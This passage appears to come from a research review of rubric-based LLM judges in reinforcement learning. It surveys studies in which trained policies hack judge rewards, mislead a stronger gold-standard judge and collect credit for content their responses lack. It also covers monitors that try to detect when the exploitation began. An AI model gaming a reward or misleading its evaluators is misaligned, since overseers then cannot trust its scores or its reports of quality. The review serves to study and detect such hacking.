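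Explanations matter even more when a bad response passes, because F is then empty and the attribution method assigns no credit or blame to any criterion. The rubric may lack a criterion, or the judge may have overlooked a failure. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from the responses and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a few repairs could have removed many mistakes. Finding those lines required correct answers for each line, which is far more labelling than one pass or fail for each response. Reading the judge's reasoning takes less work. If the judge wrote that an answer gives the blood-pressure warning when it doesn't, the judge probably made the error, but if neither the rubric nor the reasoning mentions the warning,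 the rubric probably lacks a criterion for it.

Reasoning is less useful when the fault lies in how a judge understands a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges and people interpret top scores with absolute wording, such as "Entirely accurate", differently. On one dataset, a judge seldom gave the top score for factual accuracy, though people often did. On another, five judges all gave top marks for coherence in several cases that people had rated one level lower. The paper did not test rewording these levels, and softening the wording everywhere could improve agreement with people on the first dataset but reduce it on the second.

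### Matching the repair to the fault

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses this kind of diagnosis to repair rubrics. It collects several attempts at the same task and requires the judge to give evidence for each verdict, because a high failure rate could mean that a criterion is unfair or just difficult.

Their invented example is a request to add a "Total" column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The rubric's criteria are that the column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets are unmodified. The first two attempts get the same score, although only the formulas will update when the user changes the data. The judge also has to decide whether restyling counts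 as modification.

The system's repair depends on the fault it finds:

- It rephrases a criterion that penalises good work.
- It adds a criterion when attempts differ in an important way that the rubric doesn't cover.
- It merges or deletes a criterion on which all the attempts get the same verdict, unless the task needs it.
- It replaces a criterion that the judge can't settle from the evidence.

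The design then regrades the same attempts, so any change in score comes from the rubric, and freezes the rubric once it passes.

With attempts from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the system changed 29 of 259 spreadsheet rubrics. Twenty of these were for tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. Model reviewers examined 19 of the twenty repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One cause of harm was that the revised rubric accepted a mistake all three models had made. Because the reviewers were models and the researchers graded the same attempts the system had used to repair the rubrics, Hasanbeig and colleagues present this as evidence of how the method works and do not claim that it improves grading on new attempts. The audit also can't show how much the judge's written evidence contributed.

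### When the diagnosis changes the repair

An auditor can find some faults without the judge's reasoning. A criterion that nearly every response fails, good or bad, probably demands something the task doesn't require, and a developer can find it from the verdicts without labels. Comparing similar responses can also expose a judge's error. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in which coding systems had to change a default file permission in the web framework Django. Four submissions made the same effective change and no others. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24, so at least one score was wrong.

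The distinction between a wrong criterion and a misread one also matters less when a judge repeatedly misreads the same words, because clearer wording is then a reasonable fix for both. Mehta and colleagues fixed the alliteration criterion this way.

Reading the judge's explanations matters most when a criterion catches bad responses that every other criterion misses but also fails some good ones. Deleting the criterion would lose those catches, and loosening its wording could lose some of them. If the judge merely overlooked a sentence, the developer should leave the wording alone. Attribution keeps the reading manageable because the developer needs to read only the explanations for good responses that the criterion failed. That meant one report out of 108 for the hand-written security rubric and 34, an afternoon's work, for the model's uncorrected draft.

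Even if the explanation is unfaithful, the developer can test the repair by changing the criterion, regrading the labelled responses, and checking whether the good ones now pass and the bad ones still fail. The test should include responses that the developer did not use when rewriting the criterion, since Asgari and colleagues saw a revision pass on the labelled reports and fail elsewhere. A successful test shows only that the rubric grades existing responses better. Whether editing a criterion reliably improves the policy trained on it remains an open question, which Sodhi and colleagues raised about ARGO's rubrics.

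## What the rubric and the reasoning each catch when a model is trained on the reward

Regrading old responses can confirm that a revised criterion works on them, but the policy keeps writing new ones during training. It gradually produces more of whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of response that were too rare to notice when the developer tested the rubric. A record that explained the rewards well on a fixed test set may therefore explain them badly a thousand training steps later.

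Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale come closest to directly comparing rubrics and reasoning under these conditions. The earlier estimate of how much an auditor would have to read was based on their training set.

### A large judge as the standard

To measure reward hacking at any point in training, *Rubric or Reasoning* defines a good response by the scores of a "gold-standard" judge, GPT-OSS-120B set to high reasoning effort. This judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of its judgments became training data for smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

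Some of these judges learned to output only a score. Others learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well, and then went through reinforcement learning. If the correct score was s and the judge gave ŝ, its reward was:

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A judge whose score was off by three points still earned a reward of 0.89, while an invalid score earned −1. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format. Reasoning judges take more compute to train and run, so the largest had 8 billion parameters.

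The judges then supplied the rewards for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, over up to 1,200 training steps. During training, the training judge and the gold-standard judge both scored each policy's responses to 1,000 prompts that it had not trained on. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the gold-standard judge's scores fall, the policy is hacking the reward. This measure of hacking assumes that the gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is right.

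Every policy trained on a judge that output only a score eventually hacked it. Most reached the training judge's top score of 9, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help.

### What adding rubrics changed

Liu and colleagues then gave rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge that output only a score. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric, a list of criteria, for each instruction without seeing any response, and the judge received it both while learning to score and while supplying rewards. They measured agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 for an untuned judge, and from 87.82 to 89.72 for one already tuned on the gold-standard scores. The rubrics apparently gave the untuned judge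 much of a standard that the tuned judge had mostly learned from examples.

Policies trained on the judge with rubrics still hacked the reward. They scored high with that judge but poorly with the gold-standard judge, much as policies trained without rubrics did.

So a better-informed judge did not make the reward safe to optimize. This is weaker evidence about whether a rubric helps a person notice the hacking, because the judge gave each response a single score. An auditor would have had the criteria but no verdict on any of them, as with the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tested. Verdicts on each criterion might have shown which ones the policy was exploiting.

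### When the gold standard was wrong too

Policies trained with reasoning judges raised their gold-standard scores by misleading the gold-standard judge, as the researchers found when they read the responses. Reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem because these scores climbed along with the training scores, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The failure did not show up on an independent benchmark either. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time.

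Agreement with the gold-standard judge, the usual test of a judge before training, also gave no warning:

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement | What the gold-standard scores indicated | What reading the responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Reward hacking | |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking | |
| 4B, trained on the gold-standard reasoning | 85.94 | Strong improvement | The policy was misleading the judge |
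| 8B, trained on the gold-standard reasoning | 89.34 | Strong improvement | The policy was misleading the judge |
| 4B, taught to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.10 | Reward hacking | |
| 8B, trained on brief reasoning | 79.88 | Reward hacking | |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained on its reward failed. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but training on their rewards produced opposite results on the gold-standard scores. The agreement scores didn't reveal these failures because they were measured on responses that other models had written earlier, which contained little of what the policies later learned to do.

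A stronger judge was enough to reveal the hacking of the score-only judges, but people had to read the responses to find the hacking of the reasoning judges. A sample of ten would probably have revealed it, since the same pattern ran through the 100 examples that the researchers inspected from one policy. Reading only the gold-standard judge's reasoning would not have been enough. In the example that Liu and colleagues publish, that reasoning supports the top score, and a reader can see the mistake only by going back to the user's request.

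Only the reasoning judges' policies misled the gold-standard judge, plausibly because the small judges learned its blind spots along with its reasoning. If so, the experiment favoured reasoning in a way it might not have with a different gold standard. The experiment also included no judge with both a rubric and reasoning, so it can't show whether an auditor needs both.

### Credit for content that isn't there

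In a second study, *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with a judge, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, that did grade every criterion. A panel of three stronger models scored the policy on separate test conversations and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Training reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit", meaning credit for information or an action that is missing from the response.

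To see how often awards depend on the required content, they took 1,000 responses that the judge had marked correct during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. In one copy, it removed everything that satisfied the criterion but kept the generic statements. In the other, it removed generic statements but kept the required content. Other researchers ran similar counterfactual tests on fixed responses, while this one uses text from a policy in training. The table gives the share of awards that remained after each edit.

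| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that followed the criteria perfectly would score near 0% in the first column and near 100% in the second. The required content made a difference of about 11 points for the older judge and 25 for the newer one, but most awards didn't need it. Some of the awards that remained may be due to traces of the required content, since a model made the deletions and might not have removed everything.

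These awards matter in training because GRPO standardises each reward within its group. The result is called the advantage, and its sign decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the ibuprofen question, and the judge wrongly credits answer A with telling the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist. The numbers in this example are invented.

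| Answer | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mentions no doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | −0.99 | 1.0 | +0.87 |
| B: meets all three criteria | 1.0 | +1.39 | 1.0 | +0.87 |
| C: omits the other painkiller | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.8 | −0.87 |
| D: omits the other painkiller | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.8 | −0.87 |

One wrong verdict makes training reinforce A as strongly as B and push C and D down harder, although C and D both send the user to a pharmacist. Fan and Yoon replayed recorded groups from training and found that removing a single wrong award can reverse the sign of an advantage in this way. They don't report how often this happens.

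### Repairing the credit

Fan and Yoon trace part of the problem to loose wording. A judge can reasonably credit a remark about regional differences under the criterion "considers the patient's location", but hardly under "asks for the patient's location". A reader of the rubric could spot the loose wording before training, though it is much easier to spot after seeing a response that exploits it.

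Their system, also called MetaRubric, has the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfils the requirement, coverage whether the required content is present, and support whether the response and other permitted evidence back it up. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so a response with 0.9 for satisfaction and 0 for coverage scores 0. A low coverage score points an auditor to missing content and a low support score to an unfounded claim, while a bare "no" would not show which problem occurred. However, the same judge gives all three scores and may be too generous with each. As a separate check, a small model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response.

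During training, the system also adjusts the weights and rewrites criteria that prove unclear when applied to the policy's responses. Qwen3-4B reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, compared with 72.4% with a fixed judge. Its accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations rose from 10.56 to 13.02. Removing the checks on evidence lowered that score by 1.22 points, but each setting had only one training run, so a difference that small could be due to chance. Fan and Yoon don't report repeating the deletion test on the improved judge.

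By the end of training, the system had changed 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy from the start with the finished rubric, it scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. They suggest that the order of the revisions matters because each one responds to the errors the policy is making at the time. An auditor would therefore need the earlier versions of the rubric and their dates, because the final version alone gives a poor account of what trained the policy.

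GPT-5.4-mini proposed the revisions, reviewed their meaning and supplied the reference judgments for testing them, and no person approved the revisions. In the deletion test, the same model had kept 69.8% of its awards after the evidence was deleted.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Fan and Yoon's deletion test detects a judge that misapplies a criterion. A policy can also exploit what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and used three frontier models from different companies as a reference panel.

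At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3% of the medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers all criteria, including those the response plainly failed, but a developer who saw it would probably not have expected most new credits to be wrong later.

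The judges had to explain each verdict, which helped diagnose their errors. For 53,447 wrongly given credits, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's explanations, and asked why the training judge had erred. In 36.0% of cases the judge had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 34.6% it had inferred something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it had matched the criterion too loosely. These proportions hardly changed during training or between the two judges. Studying the weak judge's early mistakes would therefore have shown what kinds to expect later, but the panel was needed to identify which credits were wrong.

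A strong judge's explanations help less when its verdicts are correct but the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

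A likely reason is the balance of the rubrics' criteria. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, so a policy can satisfy most of the rubric by adding material. A person could have noticed this imbalance before training by reading a sample of the criteria, which would have shown it more directly than reading the judge's reasoning. However, Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify the criteria, and they did not test whether changing the balance would fix the policy. Their preferences without a rubric also come from models, and Liu and colleagues showed that policies can fool several models at once.

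### Whether a reader would have caught it sooner

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fan and Yoon measured whether a person reading the rubric or the judge's reasoning would have caught the problem sooner. In both studies, the warning came from a stronger judge, an edited response or researchers who already suspected a problem.

A stronger judge can help detect reward hacking even if it isn't perfectly accurate. If it is simply stricter than the training judge, the gap between their scores should stay about the same during training, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a widening gap as a sign of reward hacking. Its remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on one template. An auditor would then need to know which criteria were used to score a response.

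The best evidence on catching hacking from training records comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they know the judge's bias because they put it there:

reward = ordinary judge's score + α × b

The value of b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The ordinary score is the reference for quality. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The researchers identified when exploitation began in each case from the growing gap between the two scores and the spread of the feature among high-scoring responses.

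They then tested whether models could find that starting point from the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, without seeing the bonus. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, and showing them the scores didn't help. An agent that compared early and late checkpoints, guessed at a shortcut and then counted how often it appeared found all six, and its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference in five of them.

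The monitors could not detect the hacking from the rubric and any single response, but they could from how the responses changed over time. People might do better or worse than the agent. The agent never saw the judge's reasoning, so the experiment can't show what the reasoning would have added. Each case also had only one planted bias, while a real judge has several at once.

The policy generally exploited features earliest when they already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training rewarded them along with those answers. In the six cases, exploitation began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A developer who read one sample of responses at step 100 would have found two policies already exploiting the bonus and seen little wrong with the other four.
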